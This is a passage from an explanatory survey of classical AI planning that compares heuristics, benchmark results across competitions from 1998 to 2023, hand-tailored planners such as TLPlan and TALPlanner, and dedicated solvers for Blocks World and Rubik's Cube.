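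To find a set, LM-cut keeps only the precondition of each action with the highest h-max value. It then draws a boundary around the facts from which the goal can be reached at no further cost, and the actions that cross the boundary form the set. In the truck problem, four sets of one action each are enough: unload at C, load at B, drive from B to C, and drive from A to B. The estimate is therefore 4, which equals h+, while h-max alone gives 3. LM-cut never counts the same unit of cost twice, so its estimate cannot exceed h+ and A* still returns an optimal plan.

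### Novelty search and portfolios

Another family of planners looks for states that differ from those already reached. The novelty of a state is the size of the smallest combination of facts that appears in it and in no earlier state. IW(1), the planner that Geffner compared with a neural network on Atari games, keeps only states with novelty 1. Each of these contains a fact that appeared in no earlier state, so IW(1) keeps at most about one state per fact.

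IW(1) fails on the truck problem. It discards the state with the loaded truck at C because it has already reached states with the empty truck at C and with the package in the truck at B, so neither fact is new. A search that also allows novelty 2 keeps the state, because the *pair* of facts is new, and finds the plan. With twenty packages there are 83 facts and 3,403 pairs, so this search would keep at most a few thousand of the three trillion states. But the truck could then never take on a third package, because every pair of facts in the resulting state would already have appeared. Best-first width search avoids this problem by ranking states by novelty instead of discarding them, and it also counts the goals still open.

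A portfolio runs several planners on the same task, usually one after another, each for a fixed share of the time. If ten planners share half an hour equally, each gets three minutes, which is equivalent to a tenfold slowdown. The portfolio can solve a task if any one of its planners can solve it in its share of the time. LAMA's scores suggest why this is often a good trade. LAMA lost 9 points out of 227 when it was slowed down tenfold, but it lost half the tasks in Elevators when it used an unsuitable heuristic. Designers usually choose the planners and their time shares by testing candidates on existing benchmark domains.

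### Twenty-five years of planners on the same tasks

Results from different competitions are hard to compare because the tasks and the hardware changed each time. For *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 29 leading planners from the 1998 to 2023 competitions, repaired their code where necessary, and ran them all on the same modern machines. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per task. The tasks came from 42 domains, with action costs removed so that the oldest planners could be included.

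A program called Autoscale produced the tasks. *Automatic Instance Generation for Classical Planning*, by Torralba, Seipp and Sievers, describes how it selects 30 tasks of increasing difficulty for each domain, so 42 domains give 1,260 tasks. The table lists HSP and every later planner that set a new record for coverage.

| Planner | Competition | Main method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1998 | h-add | 37 |
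| FF | 2000 | relaxed plans and helpful actions | 537 |
| LAMA | 2008 | FF heuristic and landmarks | 644 |
| LAMA, second version | 2011 | the same, with a different sequence of searches | 781 |
| Mercury | 2014 | relaxation that keeps some of the deletions | 819 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | portfolio | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | FF-style heuristics and landmarks with novelty search, plus a planner that doesn't list every action | 953 |

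FF brought the largest gain, and no planner from the next three competitions matched its total. Since 2008 every competition has produced a new record. Lequen and colleagues call the progress steady, although the gains range from 137 tasks in 2011 to 27 in 2023. Faster computers can't explain the improvement, because all the planners ran on the same hardware.

These totals can be roughly converted into speed, because Torralba, Seipp and Sievers designed Autoscale with the aim that running times grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 from one task to the next. Levitron solved 172 more tasks than the 2011 version of LAMA, or about four per domain. If running times grow as intended, a planner would need to be roughly 5 to 17 times faster to solve four more tasks in a domain. By the same calculation, Levitron would be 55 to 950 times faster than FF. Real running times grow much less regularly, and some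 planners run out of memory before they run out of time, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

The averages hide large differences between domains. Almost no modern planner solves more than 20 of the 30 tasks in Scanalyzer, a 2008 domain about moving plants through a greenhouse for imaging. System R, a planner from 2000 written in Prolog, solves all 30. It works backward from the goals and tries to achieve them one at a time. SimPlanner, from 2002, also pursues goals separately. It does best in Satellite, a domain about scheduling observations from space, where it solves about twice as many tasks as recent planners. System R solves only 269 tasks overall, but it has the best or joint best result in 8 of the 42 domains.

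System R received no advice about Scanalyzer, which did not exist as a competition domain when Lin wrote the planner. A planner can therefore accept any domain and still handle Scanalyzer. The newer planners that fail there either lack a suitable general method or don't use it. The difficulty is choosing the right general method for each domain, which portfolios also try to do.

LAMA's results in the 2023 competition make the progress look smaller. It came fourth out of 22 in the Satisficing Track, which rewards plan quality, and beat every entrant in the Agile Track, which rewards finding any plan quickly. In the museum's experiment, however, four of the five planners from 2023 solved more tasks than either version of LAMA. The results differ partly because coverage gives no credit for speed. DecStar, the official winner of the Agile Track, gave up landmarks to run faster, and solved 801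 tasks in the museum's experiment against 781 for the newer LAMA. Another possible reason is that the museum's 42 domains were all public before 2023, so the developers of the newest planners could test on them. The 2023 competition used new domains, which the museum left out because Autoscale did not cover them.

*LAMA 2008 and 2011* (Richter, Westphal and Helmert, 2011) had already described LAMA's entry in the 2011 competition as a reference point for the other planners.

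### How benchmarks shape the results

Lequen and colleagues excluded the whole SGPlan family from the museum, although SGPlan had placed first in 2006, because the version entered in 2008 relied on domain-specific knowledge. They confirmed this by inspecting its source code. Such a planner's score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new domain. Competitions before 2008 did not require entrants to publish their code, so outsiders could not easily check for such knowledge.

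Even among planners that follow the rules, the ranking depends on the choice of tasks. The original competition tasks have many flaws, and *Automatic Configuration of Benchmark Sets for Classical Planning*, also by Torralba, Seipp and Sievers, mentions duplicates, unsolvable tasks, trivially solvable domains and domains with modelling errors. In their work on Autoscale, the same researchers compared LAMA with two planners from 2018, Dual-BFWS and OLCFF, on four domains, first using the competition's tasks and then their own.

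| Tasks | Total | LAMA | Dual-BFWS | OLCFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original competition tasks | 85 | 70 | 80 | 77 |
| Autoscale tasks | 120 | 68 | 66 | 85 |

Dual-BFWS went from first place to last. All three planners had solved every original task in Grid, Driverlog and Rovers, so the first ranking depended entirely on the fourth domain, Snake. On harder tasks, Dual-BFWS fell behind the other two planners in Grid and Rovers and well behind them in Driverlog.

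Autoscale makes such comparisons more informative, but its choice of tasks affects what a coverage figure means. It deliberately includes some tasks that every planner can solve and some that no planner available at the time could. Levitron solved 953 tasks, about 76% of the total, but the percentage would be lower with larger tasks, so it doesn't measure the share of all planning problems that general planners can solve. Every domain also contributes the same number of tasks, regardless of how common or important it is.

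The museum also compares general planners only with one another, so its coverage results don't show whether a program written for Satellite would solve all 30 tasks in seconds or do no better than SimPlanner.

The 2026 International Planning Competition includes numeric tracks, in which conditions can refer to quantities such as fuel levels. The organisers planned to announce the results in June or July, and the competition website listed none in mid-June. Entrants have to submit their source code. The organisers keep the domains secret until the evaluation so that nobody can tune a planner to the final tasks.

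## Planners given hand-written advice about a domain

In 2000 and 2002, the International Planning Competition had a separate track for hand-tailored planners, whose teams could study a domain and write advice about it before their planner attempted the tasks. Two of the main entrants, TLPlan and TALPlanner, search forward from the initial state, as FF does, and discard any state that breaks a hand-written rule. A third, SHOP2, follows recipes that split a large job into smaller ones.

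### A rule about towers

In *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (2000), Bacchus and Kabanza explain TLPlan with an example from Blocks World. A robot hand moves blocks one at a time, placing each on the table or on another block, and it can pick up only a block with nothing on top. They found that the general planners of the late 1990s could rearrange at most 11 or 12 blocks.

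A person solving such a puzzle notices that some towers are already right and can stay. In TLPlan's advice, a clear block tops a *good* tower if the goal can be reached without moving any block in that tower. Each block must rest on whatever the goal puts under it and carry whatever the goal puts on it, if the goal mentions either. The goal also must not require the hand to hold a block from the tower, or require a block to be clear when another sits on it. A tower of blocks that the goal never mentions counts as good, and a clear block that fails any of these conditions tops a *bad* tower.

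TLPlan's rules are written in linear temporal logic, which adds statements about later states to ordinary logic. □*f* means that *f* is true now and in every later state, and ○*f* means that *f* is true in the next state. The finished Blocks World rule is □ applied to three conditions on every clear block *x*:

- good(*x*) → ○(*x* is clear, or a block *y* is on *x* and good(*y*))
- bad(*x*) → ○(nothing is on *x*)
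- *x* is on the table and the goal puts it on a block that does not top a good tower → ○(the hand is not holding *x*)

The first condition stops the planner from removing blocks from a good tower or adding a block that doesn't belong there. The second stops it from adding to a bad tower, because the hand would have to take the new block off again. The third keeps a block on the table until its destination is ready.

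Suppose B is on C, E is on A, and D is on the table by itself. The goal is a single tower with D on A, A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six steps, and the table lists what the rule permits at each one.

| Situation | Possible moves | Moves the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| start | take B off C, take E off A, pick up D | take E off A |
| holding E | put E on the table, A, B or D | put E on the table |
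| E on the table | take B off C, pick up A, D or E | pick up A |
| holding A | put A on the table, B, D or E | put A on B or on the table |
| A on B | take A off B, pick up D or E | pick up D |
| holding D | put D on the table, A or E | put D on A or on the table |

The rule removes 13 of the 21 moves: eight that would spoil a good tower, three that would add to a bad one, and two that would pick up D too early. Two of the remaining eight put a block back where it just was, so a planner that discards repeated states ignores them. That leaves one path, along which the planner reaches seven of the 866 possible states for five blocks and a hand.

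TLPlan checks the rule by progression, which turns each statement about the next state into a condition on the successors of the current one. At the start, B is on top of a good tower, and D and E are on top of bad ones. In every successor, B must therefore be clear or carry a good block, nothing may rest on D or E, and the hand may not hold D. TLPlan attaches these conditions to each successor, along with the original rule. Taking B off C violates the condition on B, because a block in the hand is neither clear nor underneath another block. TLPlan discards the resulting state without searching beyond it.

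The rule refers to whatever goal the task contains, so it works for any number of blocks and any goal that lists where blocks should be. A person has to write it once for Blocks World and doesn't have to rewrite it when the goal changes. The writer doesn't need to know how the search works, because the rule mentions only blocks and towers.

In practice, people often find such rules by watching a planner make mistakes. Linköping University's lecture slides *Control Formulas* (2019) recommend "Don't be stupid!" as a starting point. They trace a search in which the planner stacks F on B, although it will have to remove F later, and derive a rule about good towers from this mistake. The first version of the rule needs revision.

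### How much depends on the program that applies the rules

TALplanner grew out of a project on unmanned aircraft at Linköping. Doherty and Kvarnström (2000), in *TALplanner*, say that TLPlan was the only approach they found that seemed able to meet the project's needs, and they began by imitating it. In their example, a robot with one gripper moves objects between rooms, and the advice again consists of three rules. The robot may not leave a room while carrying something that belongs there. If its gripper is free, it may not leave while the room contains something that belongs elsewhere. It may pick up an object only if the goal requires that object to be in another room.

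TALPlanner uses depth-first search, which follows one branch until it succeeds or fails before trying another. This would be a poor way to search without advice, but good rules remove most of the wrong branches. Before the search begins, TALPlanner works out what each rule implies for each type of action. Where it can, it adds the resulting condition to the action's preconditions, so that it never generates the states the rule forbids. This preparation usually takes between 10 and 100 milliseconds.

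Doherty and Kvarnström compared their planner, TALPlanner, with TLPlan on tasks from the 1998 competition. On one Logistics task, TLPlan needed more than 60,000 seconds. An early version of TALPlanner with the same rules needed 15.4 seconds, and the newer version, with slightly modified rules, needed 0.39. The newer version also solved a Blocks World task with 5,000 blocks in under 20 seconds. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the differences are too large to dismiss. A hand-tailored planner's speed therefore doesn't come only from its advice, since two programs with the same advice can differ in speed by a factor of thousands.

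### Splitting a job into smaller jobs

SHOP2 is a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner, which receives a list of jobs to carry out, while other planners receive a goal to reach. (The HTN literature calls these jobs "tasks", a word used here for whole planning problems.) *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020), which describes SHOP2's successor SHOP3, explains that a person supplies the actions and a set of methods, each of which splits a job into smaller ones. The planner splits each job using a method that applies, and continues until only actions remain. If the pieces don't fit together, it backtracks and tries another method.

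A method for the truck problem might look like this:

- **Job:** deliver package *p* to place *d*
- **Applies if:** *p* is at a place *x* other than *d*
- **Smaller jobs:** go to *x*; load *p* at *x*; go to *d*; unload *p* at *d*

A second method handles "go to *y*". If the truck is already at *y*, there is nothing to do. Otherwise, the truck drives to the next place toward *y*, and the planner applies the method again.

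For the task from the beginning, a person would tell the planner to deliver the package to C and then go to A. The delivery splits into going to B, loading, going to C and unloading. Going from A to B takes one drive, as does going from B to C. The return trip splits into the drives from C to B and from B to A. Together, these make up the six steps of the shortest plan. The planner never tries unloading the package at A or driving home without delivering it, because no method includes those moves.

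So far this is much like the dedicated delivery program, but an HTN planner can hold several methods for the same job. If one route is blocked, it can try another, provided someone has written a method for it. SHOP2 can also interleave jobs, so with two packages going from B to C, it can load both before driving on, which gives the eight-step plan instead of the ten-step one. It generates actions in the order the truck will carry them out, so the current state is always available. Long and Fox (2003), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, note that this makes it easier for methods to include calculations or even calls to other programs.

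Errors in methods have different consequences from errors in control rules. TLPlan tests every state against the goal, so a bad rule can make it miss a plan or settle for a long one, but cannot make it accept a plan that fails. An HTN planner carries out the jobs it receives, so if someone listed "go to A" before the delivery, it would leave the truck at C and report success. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) reports that the 2000 competition disqualified SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, because its poorly written domain knowledge had produced plans that did not solve the tasks.

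### The 2000 competition

Bacchus organised the 2000 competition and kept TLPlan out to avoid a conflict of interest. TALPlanner won the hand-tailored track, and FF won the automatic track. The WITAS Project's *TALPlanner Wins First Prize at AIPS Planning Competition*, written by TALPlanner's own research group, gives the fullest account of the running times.

In Blocks World, TALPlanner consistently solved tasks with 500 blocks in little more than a second. System R was the only automatic planner that scaled consistently to fairly large tasks, and it took about 1,000 seconds for 50 blocks. TALPlanner presumably needed no longer for 50 blocks than for 500, which would make it several hundred times as fast as System R on 50-block tasks. FF was quick on the larger tasks it could solve, so the gap also depended on the arrangement of blocks.

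System R entered both tracks, allowing a rare comparison of the same planner with and without advice. With advice, it solved the 500-block tasks in about a minute and a half, handling ten times as many blocks as it did without advice in about a tenth of the time.

The advantage was also large in the elevator domain, where a planner has to move passengers between floors under constraints. An automatic planner called PropPlan needed 1,000 seconds for tasks with 20 items. TALPlanner solved tasks with up to 60 items, usually in less than a second, although one took more than 100 seconds. In Logistics, TALPlanner solved tasks with about 100 boxes in under a second. SHOP and System R, which also had hand-written advice, took at least 500 times as long, though SHOP's plans were somewhat shorter.

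Every hand-tailored planner that attempted FreeCell, the solitaire card game, failed on some tasks or returned very long plans, and the automatic planners were erratic too. The WITAS Project doesn't explain why, but advice can only make a planner faster if a person knows something useful about the domain. In FreeCell, the likely difficulty is that a move can look harmless and make the game unwinnable many moves later, and no short rule comparable to the one about towers is known to separate safe moves from fatal ones.

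Bacchus (2000), in *The Role of Logic in Planning*, called the results of the two tracks incomparable because one group of planners had received information that the other had not. The results are therefore unsuitable for ranking planners, but the difference between the groups is what matters for measuring the value of the information. The organisers of the next competition tried to test that difference statistically.

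### The 2002 competition

Fourteen planners took part in the 2002 competition, three of them hand-tailored. Many tasks now went beyond classical planning by including quantities such as fuel, or actions that take time. There were 508 tasks for the automatic planners and 904 for the hand-tailored ones, including a set of larger tasks intended only for them. Teams could choose which kinds of task to attempt.

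| Planner | Advice | Attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLPlan | control rules | 894 | 894 |
| TALPlanner | control rules | 610 | 610 |
| SHOP2 | methods | 904 | 899 |
| LPG | none | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | none | 508 | 331 |
| FF | none | 284 | 237 |
| FF, larger tasks | none | 76 | 70 |

LPG is the local-search planner that also appeared in the landmark experiments, and MIPS combines a compact representation of large sets of states with estimates from relaxed plans. The hand-tailored planners failed on five tasks between them. This near-perfect record excludes FreeCell, which was open only to the automatic planners in 2002 and where advice had failed two years earlier.

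### Comparing the two groups on the same tasks

Long and Fox, who organised the 2002 competition, used the Wilcoxon matched-pairs test to compare the best planners from each group on the smaller tasks, which both groups had attempted. The test ranks the tasks from the smallest difference between two planners' running times to the largest, then adds up the ranks of the tasks on which each planner was faster. An unsolved task counts as taking infinite time. If one planner is faster on the seven tasks with the smallest differences out of ten, it gets 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 and its rival gets 8 + 9 + 10 = 27, so the test finds no significant difference.

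TLPlan was consistently faster than FF on classical tasks and consistently faster than LPG on tasks with durations. SHOP2 was consistently faster than LPG on tasks with quantities. If the two planners in any of these comparisons were equally fast, a difference this consistent would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

The Wilcoxon test shows how consistently one planner wins but not by how much. To measure the size of the difference, Long and Fox divided each planner's time on a task by the average of the two planners' times. The two results add to 2, and a value of 1 means the planners were equally fast. Long and Fox treated plan quality the same way, so lower values are better for both measures.

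| Tasks | Planners | Solved by both | Normalised time | Normalised plan cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | TLPlan and FF | 97 | 0.55 and 1.45 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Fixed durations | TLPlan and LPG | 100 | 0.1 and 1.9 | 1.06 and 0.94 |
| Durations that depend on the situation | TLPlan and LPG | 93 | 0.1 and 1.9 | no significant difference |

At face value, TLPlan was about 2.6 times as fast as FF and 19 times as fast as LPG, but the LPG figure exaggerates the benefit of advice. LPG could either return the first plan it found or keep looking for better ones, and Long and Fox used only the results from the second setting. FF's results came from a version optimised for speed, so its comparison with TLPlan is fairer.

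The averages also leave out much of the information about the planners' relative speeds. A normalised time can never exceed 2, so a planner that is a thousand times slower on a task scores hardly worse than one that is fifty times slower. An average of 0.55 could mean that TLPlan was 2.6 times as fast on every task, or that it was 100 times as fast on 73% of them and 100 times slower on the rest. The averages cover only the tasks that both planners solved.

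These tests also don't measure how the gap grows with task size. Long and Fox didn't test this across the two groups because they thought the raw data already showed that the hand-tailored planners scaled better. A factor of 2.6 on small tasks is therefore compatible with the much larger differences in Blocks World in 2000. The factor of 2.6 mostly measures time lost on tasks that a general planner can already manage.

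### Plan quality

Advice did not consistently improve the plans. TLPlan's and FF's plans for classical tasks were equally good on average. On tasks with fixed durations, LPG's plans were better than TLPlan's, as one would expect given that LPG searched for longer. On tasks with quantities, the quality of SHOP2's and LPG's plans did not differ significantly.

Whether TALPlanner or LPG produced shorter plans on classical tasks depended on how the organisers measured length. When they counted every action, LPG's plans were slightly shorter, averaging 0.96 against TALPlanner's 1.04. When they counted only time points, each of which could include several actions, TALPlanner's plans were clearly shorter, averaging 0.84 against LPG's 1.16. The hand-tailored planners had a large advantage only in a set of Satellite tasks that scored plans by the data they collected.

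The rules help explain this pattern. The Blocks World rule rejects moves that are certainly wasteful, but many of the remaining choices may lead to plans of different lengths, and depth-first search takes the first plan it finds. Long and Fox thought that further work on the rules might produce better plans, and one competitor told them that with more time the team could have concentrated on the particular quality measures the tasks used.

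### Rules that seemed to prune nothing extra

Long and Fox left part of TLPlan's advantage over FF as an open question. In several classical domains, they wrote, the rules people usually describe seemed to prune only states that an FF-style heuristic would already prune, yet TLPlan was faster.

One possible explanation is the time each planner spends per state. FF computes a new relaxed plan for every state, while TLPlan only checks whether a formula is true. Bacchus drew the same contrast in 2000 between FF, which computed its guidance while it solved the task, and TALPlanner, which received its guidance in advance. If this is the explanation, the advice in those domains saved TLPlan computation at every state, and both planners explored about equally many states. Differences in programming could also account for a factor of 2.6. The organisers warn on their results page, IPC3, that implementation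 details can easily make a planner ten times faster or slower.

In Blocks World, the rule prunes more than FF's helpful actions. Of the 21 moves in the five-block example, 14 are helpful actions, while the rule permits 8. When the hand is holding E, for instance, FF's relaxed plan requires the hand to be empty. Putting E on any block or on the table achieves that, so all four moves count as helpful. FF's heuristic may still steer the search away from the bad moves, but FF must first generate and evaluate the resulting states.

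### Were the larger tasks beyond general planners?

Long and Fox state that the larger tasks of 2002 "were beyond the capabilities of any of the fully-automated planners", but they don't reconcile this with their table, in which FF solved 70 of the 76 such tasks it attempted (92%).

FF could read two kinds of task in the larger set, 98 classical tasks and 98 tasks with quantities. It attempted 76 of these 196 tasks and solved at least 70, and nobody knows how it would have done on the other 120. The 76 tasks may have come from domains that suited FF, or its developer may have stopped where it began to perform poorly. The organisers may also have meant that no automatic planner could handle the larger set as a whole, including the tasks with durations. But the organisers' statement is too strong as it stands, because some of the tasks they had set aside for planners with advice did not require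 any.

This evidence is also old. According to *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, no competition between 2002 and 2020 included HTN planners. In the museum's experiment, the best automatic planners of 2023 solved far more tasks than FF, so a hand-tailored planner would probably have a smaller lead over them than it had over FF. We don't know how much smaller, because the experiment did not include TLPlan, TALPlanner or SHOP2.

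### The work of writing advice

The running times in these comparisons exclude the time people spent writing the advice. Bacchus and Kabanza acknowledge that obtaining it adds "a significant overhead" to describing a domain, but argue that this is manageable and that the gain in speed can justify it. How soon the advice saves time overall depends on how often the planner runs. If a rule takes 40 hours to write and test and saves ten minutes per task, it takes 240 tasks to recover the time. A delivery company would reach that number quickly, but someone with a single unusual problem would never reach it.

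Nobody has measured how much effort went into writing the advice for the competition planners. Long and Fox made assessing this a secondary aim of the 2002 competition, but they report that they found no useful way to quantify it. Giving every team the same number of days would not make their effort comparable, because a large team can do more in a day than a small one, and an expert can write in an hour what takes a newcomer a week. The teams in 2002 received the tasks over about two months and wrote their advice in intense sessions over that period. One competitor said that the results would have been significantly worse with less time to prepare.

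It is hard to say what the hand-tailored results measure, because a planner's score reflects its search program, the language used for the advice, and the skill and patience of the people who wrote it. Long and Fox did not try to separate these factors. TLPlan's perfect record shows what a team that knows its own planner well can achieve in two months, which is probably more than an ordinary user would manage.

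### Could a program derive the advice?

Bacchus suggested in 2000 that a program could work out much of TALPlanner's advice before planning starts. He argued that much of it follows logically from the fact that only the listed actions can change the world.

The reasons for the rule about towers, for example, follow from the preconditions and effects in the domain description, which a domain-independent planner also receives. A block moves only when the hand takes it, and the hand can take only a clear block. A block in the wrong place therefore cannot move until everything above it has moved, so adding to a bad tower wastes effort. Nothing except the hand can disturb a good tower, so the planner never has to rebuild one that it leaves alone. The person who writes the rule adds the observation that these consequences are worth knowing.

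General planners already derive some of this advice themselves. In the five-block example, "A on B" has to come before "D on A", because a planner that put D on A first would have to take it off again to move A. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia later wrote a program that finds reasonable orderings of this kind. But their program orders the facts of one task and has to start again for the next, while the TLPlan rule covers every Blocks World task. Bacchus had in mind a longer analysis before planning, which would leave more computing time for difficult reasoning and produce something closer to the TLPlan rule. If such an analysis worked, the planner would run it once per domain and then plan at close to the speed of a hand-tailored planner, with no person involved.

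Bacchus did not expect a general theorem prover to generate control rules by itself. Unrestricted logical reasoning takes exponential time, and a domain description has endless consequences, nearly all of them useless for planning. He thought researchers would have to study the structure of particular classes of problem and design restricted forms of reasoning for each. Doherty and Kvarnström likewise considered generating control rules automatically to be highly desirable and a challenging research problem. Later researchers turned to learning systems and language models to write the advice.

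## Programs written for a single problem

A programmer writing a dedicated solver can choose what advice to include, how to store a state, which moves to consider and what to compute in advance. For Blocks World, Rubik's Cube and Sokoban, programmers have used this freedom to write programs far stronger than general planners, or at least stronger than any program with less knowledge of the puzzle. In quantum circuit layout, however, a general planner beat tools written specifically for that problem.

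### Blocks World in linear time

Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, describe a version of the unstack-and-rebuild procedure that leaves correct blocks alone. In their formulation there is no robot hand, and a single action moves a clear block from one place to another. A block is in its final position if it and everything below it already stand as the goal requires. The program has three steps:

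1. Go through each stack from the table upward and mark the blocks that are in their final positions. Once one block is wrong, every block above it is wrong too.
2. Working from the top down, move each unmarked block to the table unless it is already there.
3. Build the required stacks from the bottom up.

Each step handles every block a fixed number of times, so the running time can grow in proportion to the number of blocks. The plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one, because any plan has to move each misplaced block at least once, and this program moves each of them at most twice and never moves the others.

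Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and D is on E. The goal is to have A on E, E on B, and D on C, with B and C on the table. Only C is in its final position.

| Move | Three-step program | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to the table | A to the table |
| 2 | B to the table | B to the table |
| 3 | D to the table | D onto C |
| 4 | E onto B | E onto B |
| 5 | A onto E | A onto E |
| 6 | D onto C | |

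The program makes an unnecessary move when it puts D on the table, since C is already clear. Some moves to the table are unavoidable, however. At the start, neither A nor D can go straight to its final position, because A has to end up above E, which is under D, and D has to end up on C, which is under A. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. Moving A to the table resolves it with one extra move, whereas a plan that first moves D to the table needs a second extra move for A.

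The shortest plan in Blocks World provably has *p* − *q* + *r* moves, where *p* is the number of blocks, *q* is the number already in their final positions and *r* is the smallest number of extra moves needed to resolve every deadlock. In the example this gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Optimal planning is hard here because *r* is hard to find, and always picking the block that resolves the most deadlocks does not guarantee the shortest plan.

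Slaney and Thiébaux summarise their work on several programs written for the blocks world in *Selected papers on planning*. They showed in 1996 that methods for finding plans at most twice the shortest length run in linear time, and their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second. On average, the plans were much closer to optimal than that limit. Slaney and Thiébaux write in *Blocks World* that BWOPT, their solver for shortest plans, "copes pretty well with up to about 150 blocks". Requiring the shortest plan therefore cuts the number of blocks a dedicated program can handle by a factor of more than sixty.

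The linear-time programs handled 200 times as many blocks as System R did without advice in the 2000 competition. They took about a thousandth of the time, on computers several years older. TALPlanner, using hand-written rules, came much closer to the linear-time programs with its result on 5,000 blocks. These ratios are rough because the tasks and machines differed, and newer automatic planners would probably do better than System R.

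The three-step program uses the same insight as TLPlan's rule about good towers. It also relies on the table always having room, so clearing a stack can never lead to a dead end. BWOPT accepts a narrower range of inputs than a planner does because it needs a complete description of the final state. Gupta and Nau note that their method extends easily to goals that specify only some of the relationships between blocks.

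### Pattern databases

Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, far too many to store, although none takes more than 20 moves to solve, counting a half turn as one move. In 1997, Richard Korf published a method for finding shortest solutions with pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances for a simplified version of a problem.

In the truck problem with twenty packages, all of which start at B and have to go to C, ignoring nineteen of the packages leaves only 3 × 4 = 12 states. A program can work backward from the goal through these states and record the exact distance from each one. During the search on the full problem, it uses the positions of the truck and the one package it kept to look up the recorded distance. This distance is never an overestimate, because any plan that delivers all twenty packages also delivers that one.

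The entry for the initial state is 6, which includes the truck's return trip that the FF heuristic leaves out. But the full problem needs 44 steps because the truck has to load and unload every package, so one small table gives weak guidance. A program can take the highest value from several tables, but with one table per package that value is still only 6.

For Rubik's Cube, a natural pattern keeps the eight corner pieces and ignores the twelve edge pieces. The corners can occupy their places in 8! orders. Each corner has three orientations, but the orientations of seven determine that of the eighth, so there are 8! × 3^7, or about 88 million, arrangements, which is few enough to store in a table. Other tables can cover groups of edge pieces, and the program can use each table to guide its search toward the solved cube with just a lookup.

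Korf chose his patterns by hand. In *Domain-Independent Construction of Pattern Database Heuristics for Cost-Optimal Planning*, Haslum, Botea and colleagues (2007) gave planners a way to build pattern databases without such help, and noted that the heuristic's quality depends crucially on which patterns the program selects. A person can see that the corners of a cube form a useful group, but a planner has to discover this from the list of facts and actions.

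### DeepCubeA and standard planners on Rubik's Cube

DeepCubeA (2019) uses a neural network in place of the tables. The network receives the colors of the 54 stickers and estimates how many moves are needed to solve the cube. Training adjusts it until each position's estimate is roughly one more than the lowest estimate among the positions one move away, with the solved cube fixed at zero. A weighted A* search then uses these estimates to find a solution. Because the network estimates only the distance to the solved cube, it can't be used directly to reach any other pattern of colors.

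*On Solving the Rubik's Cube with Domain-Independent Planners Using Standard Representations* (Muppasani, Pallagani and colleagues, 2023) compares DeepCubeA with general planners. Muppasani and colleagues wrote what they believe is the first PDDL description of the standard cube. They ran Fast Downward and its extension Scorpion on 200 scrambled cubes, using A* search with limits of 30 minutes and 3.5 GB of memory. They also tested a more compact description from earlier work, written in SAS+, a notation in which each variable can take many values.

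| Program and heuristic | Solved with PDDL | Solved with SAS+ |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, no heuristic | 65 | 66 |
| Fast Downward, FF heuristic | 113 | 123 |
| Scorpion, merge-and-shrink | 95 | 90 |
| Scorpion, pattern databases inspired by Korf's | 78 | 123 |
| Scorpion, automatically chosen patterns | 73 | 120 |

Merge-and-shrink combines variables and groups similar states to build a simplified problem, then computes distances in it. DeepCubeA solved all 200 problems using its own encoding.

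A success rate of 123 out of 200, or 61.5%, overstates the planners' ability because many of the cubes were only lightly scrambled. No planner solved a cube that needed more than 13 steps, while DeepCubeA found solutions of up to 26 steps. Muppasani and colleagues also made a second set of 200 cubes, ten for each number of random quarter turns from 1 to 20. The FF heuristic solved at most 137 of these, close to the 130 that had received 13 turns or fewer.

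A well-scrambled cube usually needs more moves than that. The slides *Sokoban* (1999) compare several puzzles and give 18 moves as the typical solution length for the cube. Muppasani and colleagues estimate that the planners can solve only 0.0001% of all positions, so the planners would almost never solve a cube in a randomly chosen position.

The reported plan quality is misleading in the opposite direction. Muppasani and colleagues state that all of the planners' solutions on the first set were optimal when half turns were available, against only 18% of DeepCubeA's. But they counted a solution as optimal if it had no consecutive turns that a single turn could replace, such as two quarter turns of the same face, even if a shorter solution existed. They had trained DeepCubeA with quarter turns only, so it needed two moves for every half turn and failed the test whenever a solution included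 one.

A* without a heuristic always finds a shortest plan for the moves it has, but in their own results only 39% of its solutions passed the test when it was limited to quarter turns. DeepCubeA's score of 18% therefore reflects its set of moves as well as the quality of its search. A score of 100% also does not prove that the solutions found with the FF heuristic were optimal, since that heuristic can overestimate.

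The planners were also at a disadvantage because they used ordinary A*, which spends much of its time ruling out shorter plans, whereas DeepCubeA's weighted A* gives up the guarantee of optimality for speed. The experiment didn't include a greedy search like that of FF and LAMA, so it doesn't show how many cubes a planner could solve if any solution would do. The planners also had to build their pattern databases within the 30 minutes, while DeepCubeA was trained beforehand.

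The pattern databases inspired by Korf's solved 123 cubes with the SAS+ encoding but only 78 with PDDL. The SAS+ version has 20 variables, one for each movable piece. Fast Downward converts the PDDL version into 480 variables with two values each, and a state takes up 60 bytes instead of 16. A few SAS+ variables describe several whole pieces, while a few of the converted PDDL variables describe only a few yes-or-no facts, which probably explains most of the difference. The way a domain is described can therefore help or hinder a planner considerably, even when the description contains no advice for the planner.

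The DeepCubeA program that solved these cubes contained a network trained only on the cube, so its advantage over the planners is that of a dedicated solver. Muppasani and colleagues call DeepCubeA domain-independent because the general learning method that produced this network also works for other puzzles.

### Features and advisors for Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player walks through a maze and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck. According to the 1999 slides, Sokoban has about 10^98 possible states, compared with 10^19 for Rubik's Cube, and a typical solution length of 260.

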